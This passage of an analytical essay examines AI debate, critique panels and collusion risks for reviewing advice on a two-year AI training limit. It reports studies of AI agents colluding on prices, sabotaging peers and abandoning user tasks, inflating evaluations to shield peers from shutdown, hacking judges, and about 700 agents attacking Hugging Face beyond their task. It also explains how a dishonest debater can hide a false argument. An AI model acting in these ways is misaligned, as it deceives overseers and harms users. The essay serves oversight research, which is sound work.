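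Microsoft claims that Critique scored 7.0 points, or 13.88%, higher than the best system in the paper that introduced DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. Microsoft ran this test itself, took the other systems' scores from the paper and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the grader. It also reports that Critique beat the single-model version by 3.33 points for breadth and depth and 2.58 for factual accuracy. Neither comparison shows that the reviewer has to be a rival model. A second pass by the first model might have produced much of the gain, as revising alone did in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments.

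In a third design, the models debate until they converge. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Machines Argue* describes work by Hamza Mudassir, a Cambridge lecturer who also runs an AI start-up. His team had four LLMs debate how to turn around a brewery and how to handle harassment at a company. Another model wrote the debaters' personalities, and the set-up led each debater to treat the others as human, which could encourage sycophancy.

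On the brewery question, the article rates the models far above a group of MBA students, partly because the models produced four times as much material in less than a quarter of the time. On harassment, the models matched a British head of human resources but did worse than specialists from Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Middle East, who understood the local company culture. The comparison did not include one model working alone, so it is not evidence that debating helped. The specialists' advantage is more informative, because discussion cannot supply a fact that none of the models has. For the two-year limit, the missing fact might be how a rival government's ministries really make decisions.

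### A sequence for the two-year limit

The officials could run the exchange as follows:

1. Save each critic's answer to the bare question.
2. Assign the sides, matching them where possible to what each critic recommended in that answer.
3. Give each critic the memo, the ten claims and any extra documents in a separate session. Ask for written objections, each tied to a claim where one fits, and a list of facts that the memo leaves out.
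4. Combine the objections and facts into one document without the critics' names, in random order. Leave out their stated confidence. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, between 79% and 96% of the first confidence scores were the maximum of 100, so they hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.
5. Send the document to all three critics and to the advisor for one written reply. A critic that withdraws an objection must name the fact or argument that changed its answer.
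6. Hold a second round only if the first produced a new fact or a new objection.
7. Collect a final list of objections from each critic separately.
8. Have an official write the summary and attach the original objections, including any that a critic withdrew. If a model drafts it, use one that is neither the advisor nor a critic.

Agreement at the end means little by itself. In one of Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, an average of 90% of a team's members gave the same answer after discussion, but the teams were right only 61% of the time. An exchange has probably collapsed into agreement if:

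- critics withdraw objections without citing anything new;
- an objection disappears from the final lists although nobody answered it;
- a fact that one critic contributed appears in nobody else's reply;
- the critics start to use the same phrases or put their points in the same order;
- a critic with an assigned side stops arguing for it after seeing that the other two disagree.

If several of these signs appear, the officials should set the discussion aside and work from the objections the critics wrote before it began.

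## Judging a debate that no outcome will settle

After the exchange, an official has the memo, the critics' objections and the advisor's replies, and must decide who is right. Debate theory gives some reason to expect the truth to win, provided the judge can correctly decide the last point in dispute, but many disputes about the two-year limit end at a point that nobody can check. Debate has helped human judges in several experiments, but only on questions with known answers.

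### The original case for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models state their answers and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum: one side gains whatever the other loses, so each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, as long as the two do not cooperate.

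"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where somebody should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller can check Bob's claim about the passport without fully comparing the two places. The possible arguments about the holiday form a tree with far too many branches to read. A debate follows only one branch, but because two strong opponents chose it, the result is evidence about the whole tree.

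Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six.

1. She has to split her total, and claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15.
2. Bob challenges the second count. She now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
3. Bob challenges the second count again. She claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15.
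4. Bob challenges the last pair, and she claims that 15 is prime.
5. The judge divides 15 by 3.

The parts must add up to the total, so a false total always leaves a false part for Bob to challenge. For a range of about a million numbers, 20 splits are enough. Irving and colleagues prove a general version, in which a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and the paper presents it as an analogy for debates between real models.

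For real debates, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper acknowledges that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. It also notes that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the coin is never revealed.

### Where the narrowing ends for the two-year limit

Some disputes about the limit narrow in the way the theory requires. Suppose a critic objects that a state could evade the limit by splitting a large training run into several small ones. The advisor replies that the draft agreement counts all the computation used to train a model, and the critic answers that it counts only computation at a single site. An official can settle this by reading the draft.

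The comparison with licensing goes differently. A critic argues that licensing large runs at home would reduce the risk just as much. The advisor replies that rivals would keep building larger models. The critic says rivals are racing mainly because they fear falling behind, so they would slow down too. The advisor says rivals would use the time to catch up. Whether rivals would slow down is a much narrower question than whether to offer the limit, but to answer it the official must predict how foreign leaders would behave in a situation that may never arise. Both sides can quote those leaders' speeches, and the official can check the quotations but must still judge whether the leaders meant what they said.

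A dispute about how much of a national lead to give up comes down to preference. The official can pick a winner here too, but that choice will reflect the official's own values.

Narrowing the dispute is still useful, because ministers learn which forecast or preference their decision depends on. The official should record where each dispute ended and keep the verdicts separate. Suppose the critic wins on the wording of the draft and the advisor wins on the intentions of foreign leaders. It would be wrong to call the overall result a draw, because the first verdict is a finding, while the second is one official's opinion on a question whose answer may never be known.

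### How an incomplete debate misleads

A debate can mislead even when every statement in it is true. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows this with a simple model called feature debate. In this model, the world consists of separate facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each argument truthfully reveals one fact, and the judge updates correctly but hears only a fixed number of arguments.

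Suppose the limit will work only if four conditions hold: rivals sign, inspectors get access, nobody can hide a data centre, and nobody can get around the threshold. The judge thinks the conditions are independent and gives each a 50% chance of holding. In fact all four hold. Each side may make two arguments.

1. The judge starts with a belief of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 6%, that the limit will work.
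2. The advisor proves the first condition, which raises the belief to 12.5%.
3. The critic reveals a true but irrelevant fact, and nothing changes.
4. The advisor proves the second condition, which raises the belief to 25%.
5. The critic reveals another irrelevant fact, and the debate ends.

The judge now gives the limit a 25% chance of working, although it is certain to work. With four arguments a side, the advisor could have proved the whole case. In the model, a debate is reliable if each side can make as many arguments as there are relevant facts. With even one argument fewer, the result can be as wrong as possible. Equal word limits therefore favour the critic when a recommendation depends on many conditions, because the critic only has to leave some of them in doubt, so the advisor should have room to defend each one.

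In other debates, such as the holiday debate, every new fact reverses the conclusion, so the last speaker wins if the debate stops too early. A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that the opponent must spend one or more turns explaining away.

Kovařík and Carey derive a warning sign that officials can check without knowing the answer. The officials can run the debate twice, changing which side speaks last, and show the two versions to different judges. Suppose the judges give the limit a 40% chance of working when the critic speaks last, and 70% when the advisor does. In the model, the debate's possible error is then at least half the difference, or 15 percentage points. A small difference is much less informative, since in the example with four conditions the judge ends at 25% whoever speaks last.

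### Arguments that nobody can fault

The critic may know that the advisor's conclusion is wrong but be unable to say where the argument fails. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated-argument problem, which they found when they tested debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges.

A dishonest debater can construct such an argument mechanically. To defend a false conclusion F, it picks a statement A that has about an even chance of being true, and claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, so is F". Exactly one of these claims is false, but an opponent who knows nothing about A cannot tell which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, which produces four claims, again with only one false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, and an official who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one.

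The honest opponent can say only that each claim in the flawed argument has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of the same length, so the judge can hardly tell the flawed argument from the sound one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if they could find its flaws by checking at random. The argument has to be short, or robust enough that only a large number of flaws would overturn it.

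This is a problem for long policy memos and for honest experts who, like the retired negotiator, cannot write out all their reasons and so could lose the debate even when they are right.

### Two protocols that demand robust arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the error. A prover, here the advisor, breaks its claim into subclaims. An estimator, here a critic, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover must then dispute one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins. Against the argument with 1,024 claims, the estimator can give every claim a probability slightly below 1, and the prover cannot show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable.

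An estimator can defeat some sound arguments in the same way. Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent steps all being right. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument is about 90% likely to be right. If each is 99% likely, this falls to 37%. The protocol therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion much. This means that a true claim loses if it has no stable argument. The 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability.

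Brown-Cohen and colleagues say these rejections err on the side of safety, because an honest estimator can still defeat false claims on average when stability fails. That makes sense when rejecting a claim means not using an AI system. It is less reassuring for the two-year limit, where rejecting sound advice might let a dangerous race continue.

A newer protocol lets the critic object to fragile arguments directly. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic then either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim to dispute further.

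Suppose the advisor says that 60 of 90 studies support its view of inspections, and everyone has agreed to go by the majority. If the majority doesn't support that view, at most 45 of the studies do, so at least 15 of the 60 are misreported. A critic who checks one of the 60 at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing a false report, and ten checks give about a 94% chance. If the advisor claims only 50 studies out of 99, a single false report could reverse the majority. One random check might then have only a one in fifty chance of finding it, so the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

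Debate avoids even more checking when the subclaims need arguments of their own. With three levels and 99 subclaims under each claim, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims at the lowest level. If every level has the same two-thirds majority as the example, a single run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and 64 runs have about a 63% chance.

This protocol's guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier protocol's holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts without assuming anything about how they reach them.

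All four theories demand more of a judge than the officials can fully provide:

| Theory | What the judge must do | Difficulty with the two-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Decide the final statement correctly | The final statement may be a forecast or a preference |
| Feature debate | Start with accurate probabilities, update them correctly and be able to check any single fact | Nobody has a record of similar offers from which to estimate the probabilities |
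| Prover-estimator debate | Judge the smallest subclaims correctly | Specialists may disagree even about those, and the case may have no stable version |
| The 2026 protocol | Judge the last subclaim correctly, under a combining rule fixed in advance | Nobody has agreed how to combine treaty history with the interests of rival states |

### What the experiments found

Early evidence came from debates between people. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them experienced debaters from New York University. The questions were about science fiction stories. Debaters could read the stories, but judges saw only the short quotations that debaters revealed. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced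 the human debaters, there was no difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy.

In 33% of the judges' mistakes in that study, the judge had ended the session too early, either after one round or immediately after switching answers. An official who has just changed their mind should therefore ask for one more reply. The researchers also showed judges the correct answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes, but officials who judge advice on the two-year limit will never be shown a correct answer.

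People have stronger opinions about public health than about unfamiliar stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points, to 60.0%. Both groups improved by about 7 points after debate, but among the sceptics the advantage of debate over consultancy was too small to rule out chance.

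The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, described earlier, found a larger gain in judges' accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers made sure that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Because the judges were choosing between two statements, 57.6% is only a little better than guessing.

Confidence was some guide to who was right. The researchers pooled the judges from the group discussions with those who were asked about the exact claim they had seen debated. Of all these judges, 61.3% chose the correct statement, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. Weighting votes by confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while discussing a debate after reading it barely changed group accuracy. It therefore seems better to have several officials read the exchange and vote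 separately than to have them agree on a verdict in a meeting. This is only modest evidence, because the researchers calculated the voting results from judgements collected for other conditions.

The same debates gave mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title says that weaker models do not correct their judgements through debate, which is a fair summary but leaves out GPT-5.2's improvement. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These were right 78.5% of the time after debate, more often than the human judges.

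*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, suggests why AI judges differ. The researchers paired weaker judges with stronger debaters on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

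A critic seems to help only if it knows something the judge does not and the judge tests what it says. Further rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so one good critique may be enough. The researchers say it is untested whether any of this applies to questions whose answers cannot be checked automatically. For the two-year limit, an official can test an objection about the draft's wording but can hardly test one about a rival leader's intentions. An AI judge has the same difficulty and may also favour models that make mistakes similar to its own. If the officials use an AI judge, they should require it to state how it checked each objection, and they should treat any verdict reached without a check as provisional.

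All of these studies scored judges against known answers. They needed those answers to calculate accuracy, but this limits what the results show about advice. When an answer is known, somebody has usually found decisive evidence, which a debater may be able to show the judge. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly when the judge already has all the information. The officials may therefore gain most from debate where the models know facts that they do not. Where both sides and the officials have the same facts but draw different conclusions, the experiments give little reason to trust the winner. Proxy questions can only partly fill this gap in the evidence.

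### Combining judgements that depend on one another

Once the officials have judged each part of the dispute, they have to combine those judgments. Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that current protocols have no satisfactory way to do this when the parts are uncertain and depend on one another. They make two separate objections.

Breaking up a question does not remove the need for judgement. Existing protocols assume that a person can answer each part clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about some parts as much as about the whole. The paper accepts that breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. It is an open question whether they are, both for the research the paper discusses and presumably for arms control.

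The other objection concerns the combining step. Standard debate turns a claim into a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if every part is true. An overall judgement about the two-year limit instead combines probabilities, which may be related in complicated ways. Suppose the officials give a 50% chance that the agreement will have strict inspections and a 50% chance that rivals will sign. If these were independent, the chance of getting both would be 25%. But rivals may be much less willing to sign a strict agreement. If the chance that they sign falls to 20% when inspections are strict, the chance of getting both is only 10%. Both estimates can therefore be right, and an answer that assumes they are independent can still be two and a half times too high.

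Barnes and Christiano had already proposed making each answer conditional on the earlier ones, which partly solves the problem. The officials would ask how likely rivals are to sign if inspections are strict, which gives the correct product of 0.5 × 0.2. This works for a short chain of claims, but ten related true-or-false claims have 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody could estimate them all separately.

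Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which engineers have proposed for safety cases. These diagrams show which claims influence which others, with probabilities attached to the links. They reduce the number of estimates, because each claim needs probabilities only for the claims that influence it directly. They also give critics something specific to challenge, such as a missing link between strict inspections and willingness to sign. However, somebody has to draw the diagram, and if the advisor and every critic miss the same link, the calculation will give a precise but wrong answer.

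Another suggestion, called compactification, is to replace a large body of evidence with a few new pieces of work that capture what it taught. A separate model tries to predict the conclusions of the original evidence from the new work, and its success measures the quality of the replacement. With fewer pieces, there would be fewer connections between them to model. But if an advisor replaced fifty papers about arms control with two new case studies, the case studies would reproduce any mistake that all fifty papers shared, because the test measures how well they predict what the papers concluded.

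Bowkis and colleagues also call for new protocols. The protocol with random checks, published five months later, addresses part of the objection. Its guarantee does not require errors to be independent, because the critic has the same minimum chance of exposing a lie however the false reports are related. But each subclaim must be true or false, and the debaters must agree at the start on the rule for combining them. If all 60 supporting studies depend on one bad assumption about inspections, every report about them can be accurate and the majority still wrong. The debaters are then disputing whether counting studies was a sensible rule, which is again a matter of judgement.

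### Persuading the judge

If a debater wins with a bad argument about a number, someone can later discover the mistake. A question that never resolves offers no such check, so the only measure of success is persuading the judge. Training models on the judge's verdicts would therefore have the same weakness as training them on approval.

Judge hacking is when a debater learns to exploit a judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training against a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to hack the judge. The researchers could observe both effects because mathematics has right answers. In debates about arms control, they could not tell from an increase in wins whether the arguments had become sounder or only more persuasive.

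The COVID-19 experiment shows how easily one persuasive model can mislead people. In 140 consultancy sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had begun with the right one. Only 49.3% of those judges still had the right answer at the end. Consultants who argued for the right answer were more persuasive, winning over 74.7% of judges who had begun with the wrong one. Adding an opponent helped judges with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates.

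If two sides are equally persuasive, their persuasiveness may cancel out, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence. A study of human debaters by Michael and colleagues gives this some support. It compared people with GPT-4, which was the weaker debater, and found that judgements tended to be more accurate in debates when the debaters were more skilled, but less accurate in consultancies when the consultants were. In 46% of the judges' mistakes after human debates, the honest side had missed a useful argument or quotation. A better debater would presumably miss fewer.

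But equally skilled debaters are not always equally persuasive on a particular question. In the example with four conditions, both debaters played perfectly and the judge still reached the wrong conclusion, because one side had more to prove. An official who dislikes agreements with rivals will find the critic's case easier to accept, and a skilled critic will use this. In Carro and colleagues' tests with panels of identical AI judges, minority members who held the right answer gave it up more often than those who held the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models, so false positions have no general advantage, but the result from the identical panels suggests that the truth can be at a disadvantage even when the judges are equally capable.

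Small differences in skill may also matter more as models improve. Suppose a judge scores each side by adding the debater's skill to the strength of their evidence, and the evidence gives the advisor a 1-point advantage. If the advisor has 3 points of skill and the critic has 3.3, the advisor wins by 0.7. If both become ten times as skilled, the critic's lead in skill grows to 3 points, and the critic wins by 2. This illustration leaves out the evidence that better debaters would uncover. But when both sides have already presented all the evidence, extra skill can improve little except the presentation.

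Even if the two sides' arguments balance perfectly, the judge can still be wrong. If the evidence is also thin, the judge is left with roughly the opinion he or she started with. Officials should record each judge's opinion before the debate to see whether the verdict adds anything to it.

Officials can also test whether a model's persuasive skill swayed the judges by having the models swap sides and showing the new debate to different judges. Suppose one model first defends the limit while a rival attacks it. If the same model wins both debates, the judges are probably responding to its skill. Skill is a less likely explanation if the limit wins both times, although the judges may simply favour limits. The swap is unfair if one model refuses to argue properly for a side, so an official should read both transcripts before comparing the verdicts.

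## How likely AI critics are to collude, and what makes it less likely

A debate exposes mistakes only if the debaters oppose each other. Suppose all three critics notice a loophole that lets a state split a large training run into smaller ones, but none of them mentions it. The official then judges the debate without hearing about it. The critics might stay silent because they agreed to, because each guessed what the others would do, or because each is inclined to go easy on other models. Running the critics separately almost rules out an agreement but does not remove the inclination to go easy, which is probably the most serious of these dangers with current models.

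### Three routes to the same silence

To make an explicit agreement, critics need a channel for settling terms, and each needs a reason to keep to them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions that help human cartels: there are few members, they deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do, all of them clearly gain, newcomers find it hard to enter, and outside supervision is weak. Members also need a way to punish cheating. Repeated dealings provide one, because a firm that undercuts the others today can lose its share of the profits later.

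Critics could coordinate without communicating if they shared an incentive and were similar enough to predict one another. Similarly, two people who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the main clock without having arranged it, because each expects the other to think of it.

If training has made a model avoid damaging other models' standing, it will soften its review even when it has no incentive to do so and is the only critic. This is not strictly collusion, because the critics do not act together. It also differs from an innocent shared error, because the critic has detected the flaw. But if all three critics have this disposition, the officials get the same soft reviews that an agreement would have produced.

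| Route | What it needs | What a one-off review on separate machines removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | A channel, a shared incentive and usually repeated dealings | The channel and the repeated dealings | Very little |
| Tacit coordination | A shared incentive and similar reasoning; repeated dealings help | The repeated dealings and any sight of the other reviews | The incentive and the similar training |
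| Disposition to go easy on models | Similar training, and some sign that a model wrote the advice | Nothing | All of it |

This protection lasts only while the critics are kept separate. Once the officials circulate the combined objections for a reply, each critic can see what the others left out.

### The argument that varied critics will not collude

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people can get trustworthy answers from a group of highly capable AI systems without trusting any one of them. He restated the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which lists six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it. The three critics meet some of each:

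| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | The three critics |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Few |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can spoil it | One critic can expose the loophole, if the officials take a lone objection seriously |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Different developers, but overlapping training and errors |
| Free communication | Limited channels | No channel during the first reviews |
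| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others cannot easily observe | Single and unobserved during the first reviews |
| Everyone knows the circumstances | Participants lack this knowledge | Unclear, since the models may have read about panels like this one |

Drexler adds that designers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions that disrupt collusion. For instance, varied critics catch more bad answers, and a system with few connections between its parts is easier to manage. He claims only that people can build groups of AI systems in which collusion fails, not that every group is safe from it.

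Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely about AI risk, describes a similar hope in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He compares people who oversee advanced AI to an eight-year-old hiring somebody to run a company. The child might get the candidates to criticise one another, and would then need to verify only basic factual claims to know who was best. That last step is a problem for the two-year limit, where many disputes do not end in a fact anybody can verify. In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, published in 2022, Karnofsky listed the dynamics of these checks and balances among the uncertain factors that seemed most important to him.

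A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a critic gains g if every critic stays silent about the loophole and the limit goes ahead. If it reports the loophole, it gains r instead. If it stays silent but another critic reports the loophole, it gains nothing. There are n critics, and each of the others independently stays silent with probability q. Silence then pays if:

q^(n − 1) × g > r

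With three critics and a q of 0.8, the left side is 0.64 × g, so a critic gains by staying silent only if g is more than about 1.6 times the reward for reporting. With ten critics, g has to be more than about 7.5 times the reward. Officials can therefore discourage silence by adding critics, rewarding reports, or making each critic less sure that the others will stay silent. But if a critic gets nothing for reporting the loophole, any gain from silence is enough to favour it, however many critics there are.

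### The argument that capable models would find terms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, expects very capable systems to overcome such obstacles. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) is partly a response to his view (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can). It describes his concern that systems with different goals would cooperate well enough to function as one. They might cooperate voluntarily, with checks and balances among themselves, and still act towards people like an unchecked government.

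This argument applies even to systems with different goals. Avoiding correction or replacement can serve both models' goals, and they can divide the benefits later. Some deal could benefit both unless every gain for one were an equal loss for the other. The argument assumes that capable systems could predict one another's reasoning much better than people can. In the calculation above, this makes q depend on what the critic decides. If the critics reason so similarly that each can treat its own decision as a guide to the others', then q is close to 1 for a critic that stays silent. The critic then does better by staying silent whenever g is larger than r, whether there are three critics or thirty.

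Experiments with current models support parts of both arguments. Anthropic told each of three copies of one model to convert the same piece of software to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed, and they sabotaged one another's work. Similarity also failed to produce cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if all of them do it. The agents could talk to one another, yet they all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

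The software conflict also gives some support to Yudkowsky's view. With two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers abandoned their user's task. The agents had different aims, but they agreed on terms and put those terms above their instructions. However, in many of the truces across the models tested, the agents also asked a person to intervene, which is the opposite of what colluding critics would do.

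Drexler's conditions seem a better guide than Yudkowsky's argument to how a panel of current models in separate sessions would behave, because the critics can't negotiate and would have to recognise a shared interest and act on it within a single review. Yudkowsky's argument becomes stronger as models get better at predicting one another. It also applies more to a debate between two models than to a large, varied panel, because only two parties have to cooperate.

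### Evidence of agreement and tacit coordination

Anthropic's clearest example of an agreement comes from a pricing game in which three to eight agents competed as sellers. All had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Competition should push prices down towards cost, but when the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on explicit price floors.

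Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. It may be, but matching prices do not prove it, because honest competitors with equal costs would also end up charging the same. A price that stayed well above cost would suggest collusion, but Anthropic's account does not give the price. Idowu and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a 2020 simulation by Calvano and others, in which simple learning programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. However, those programs played the same game many times, while a critic reviews the memo only once.

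Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, examined whether agents carry out the collusion they discuss. They gave teams of agents a shared task, such as dividing up software work, and opened a private channel between two of them. The instructions did not suggest that the pair should use it to collude. The researchers compared each team with the same team on the same task without the channel, using 19 models and two measures:

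- An AI judge read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.
- A calculation compared how close the pair came to the best results available to them with how close the other agents came to theirs. The difference is the pair's advantage.

The private channel raised the average score for collusive talk by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, and about half would show an increase by chance. The researchers call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude in their messages but often choose actions that do not serve the plan.

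A longer test of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, did find an increase in advantage. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model after it had already shown a large effect. Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones, which is mildly reassuring for officials who choose the most capable critics.

These agents often failed to act on their plans, but that is less reassuring about critics. An agent in the experiment talks first and then has to choose a task, and the collusion can break down between the two steps. A critic only has to write a review, so it can collude just by leaving out the loophole.

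### Evidence that models favour other models

Models might also treat one another kindly without any plan to do so. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes an earlier study, *Peer Preservation* (Potter and others), in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from being shut down. Inflating its evaluation was one way they did this. The officials should fear something similar, because a critic also evaluates another model's work. But a critic of the memo has less reason to be protective, since a bad review would usually lead to a revised memo rather than the advisor's shutdown.

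Cassel and colleagues tested five models in seven settings. They counted how often a model did something that appeared considerate towards another, such as comforting a struggling agent or giving up its own computing time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38% of the time on average, and the other four between 27% and 32%. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often towards models from their own families, while Grok 4.3 did so less often towards other Grok models. Averaged across the settings, each model's rates towards its own family and towards others differed by at most 13 percentage points.

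For Claude, the other agent's label mattered more than the model behind it. In a setting where Claude could share resources, it shared them 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but 15% of the time with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Claude usually did not mention the other agent's identity when it explained these choices. It usually cited efficiency when it shared with an agent labelled Claude, and its own task when it withheld resources from another family. A critic's explanation for a mild review may therefore leave out the real reason.

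These results do not show that critics are more lenient towards models from their own family, because sharing computing time is different from withholding an objection. Cassel and colleagues state that nobody has established a link between this kind of regard and collusion in current models. In one of their settings, which was closer to oversight, Claude monitored a conversation between agents. It seemed to favour its own family at first, but the gap did not reappear when the researchers repeated the test. However, they cite research on AI graders in which the label on an answer changed the grade and increased Claude's preference for its own work.

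### How artificial the experiments are

A common criticism of such experiments, that the researchers supply the motive, applies to the pricing game. Each agent was trying to maximise profit, and higher prices were an obvious way to do it. The experiment shows that the agents could recognise a shared interest and act on it quickly, but not that they would have looked for one without that aim.

In Nakamura and colleagues' study, collusive talk depended heavily on the instructions. With neutral instructions, the score for collusive talk rose by at least one point in only 2 of the 19 models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, it rose by that much in 15. Some of the change under neutral instructions may come from extra conversation, because the private channel gave the pair more opportunity to communicate as well as secrecy. Most of the teams consisted of copies of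 one model, so the study provides little evidence about critics from rival developers.

Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. They might misbehave to play along with an obviously dramatic scenario, or behave better than they would in real use. Cassel and colleagues found that models mentioned this suspicion in fewer than 1% of transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

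In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a case that is harder to dismiss as the product of a script. According to Cassel and colleagues, roughly 700 agents joined the attack, which was outside the scope of their task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and attributed their participation to "a general inclination to help their peers". Some agents risked their own scores to test techniques for the others. Commentators disagree about whether this was altruism, a kind of advance commitment or a habit from training. The agents came from one developer and could exchange messages throughout, so the incident is a strong argument for separating critics. It is weaker evidence that three models from rival companies would collude without communicating.

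### Why the results transfer poorly to policy advice

The experiments had benchmarks that the memo lacks. In the pricing game, researchers could compare the agents' prices with their costs. Nakamura and colleagues could calculate the best result available to a team and measure how far short the team fell. Nobody knows what the best possible critique of the two-year limit would contain, so nobody can measure how much a critic has held back.

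Officials can't tell from a mild review whether the critic missed the loophole or withheld it, and they should also expect three mild reviews if the memo is good. Idowu and colleagues describe a version of this problem for AI systems in general, which arises because similar training can make independent behaviour look coordinated and because nobody knows what honest competition would look like in new applications.

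It is also unclear what the critics would gain by colluding. A seller earns more in every round that prices stay high, but a critic's session ends when it submits its review. The critics could still share a stake in the two-year limit, which would bind all their developers and could delay the models that succeed them. They would share much less of a stake in a memo on probation contracts. The officials should therefore take more precautions when advice concerns limits on AI, the oversight of AI models or the business of their developers. Critics that all dislike a limit could also collude by exaggerating its faults.

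No study supports a probability for any of the three routes. Critics in separate sessions are very unlikely to agree explicitly to collude, since they have no means of doing so. Tacit coordination is possible, but it requires each critic to identify a shared interest, predict that the others will identify it too, and act on that prediction in a single attempt. A disposition to be lenient requires none of this, and researchers have observed something like it in several current models.

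### Countermeasures from human institutions

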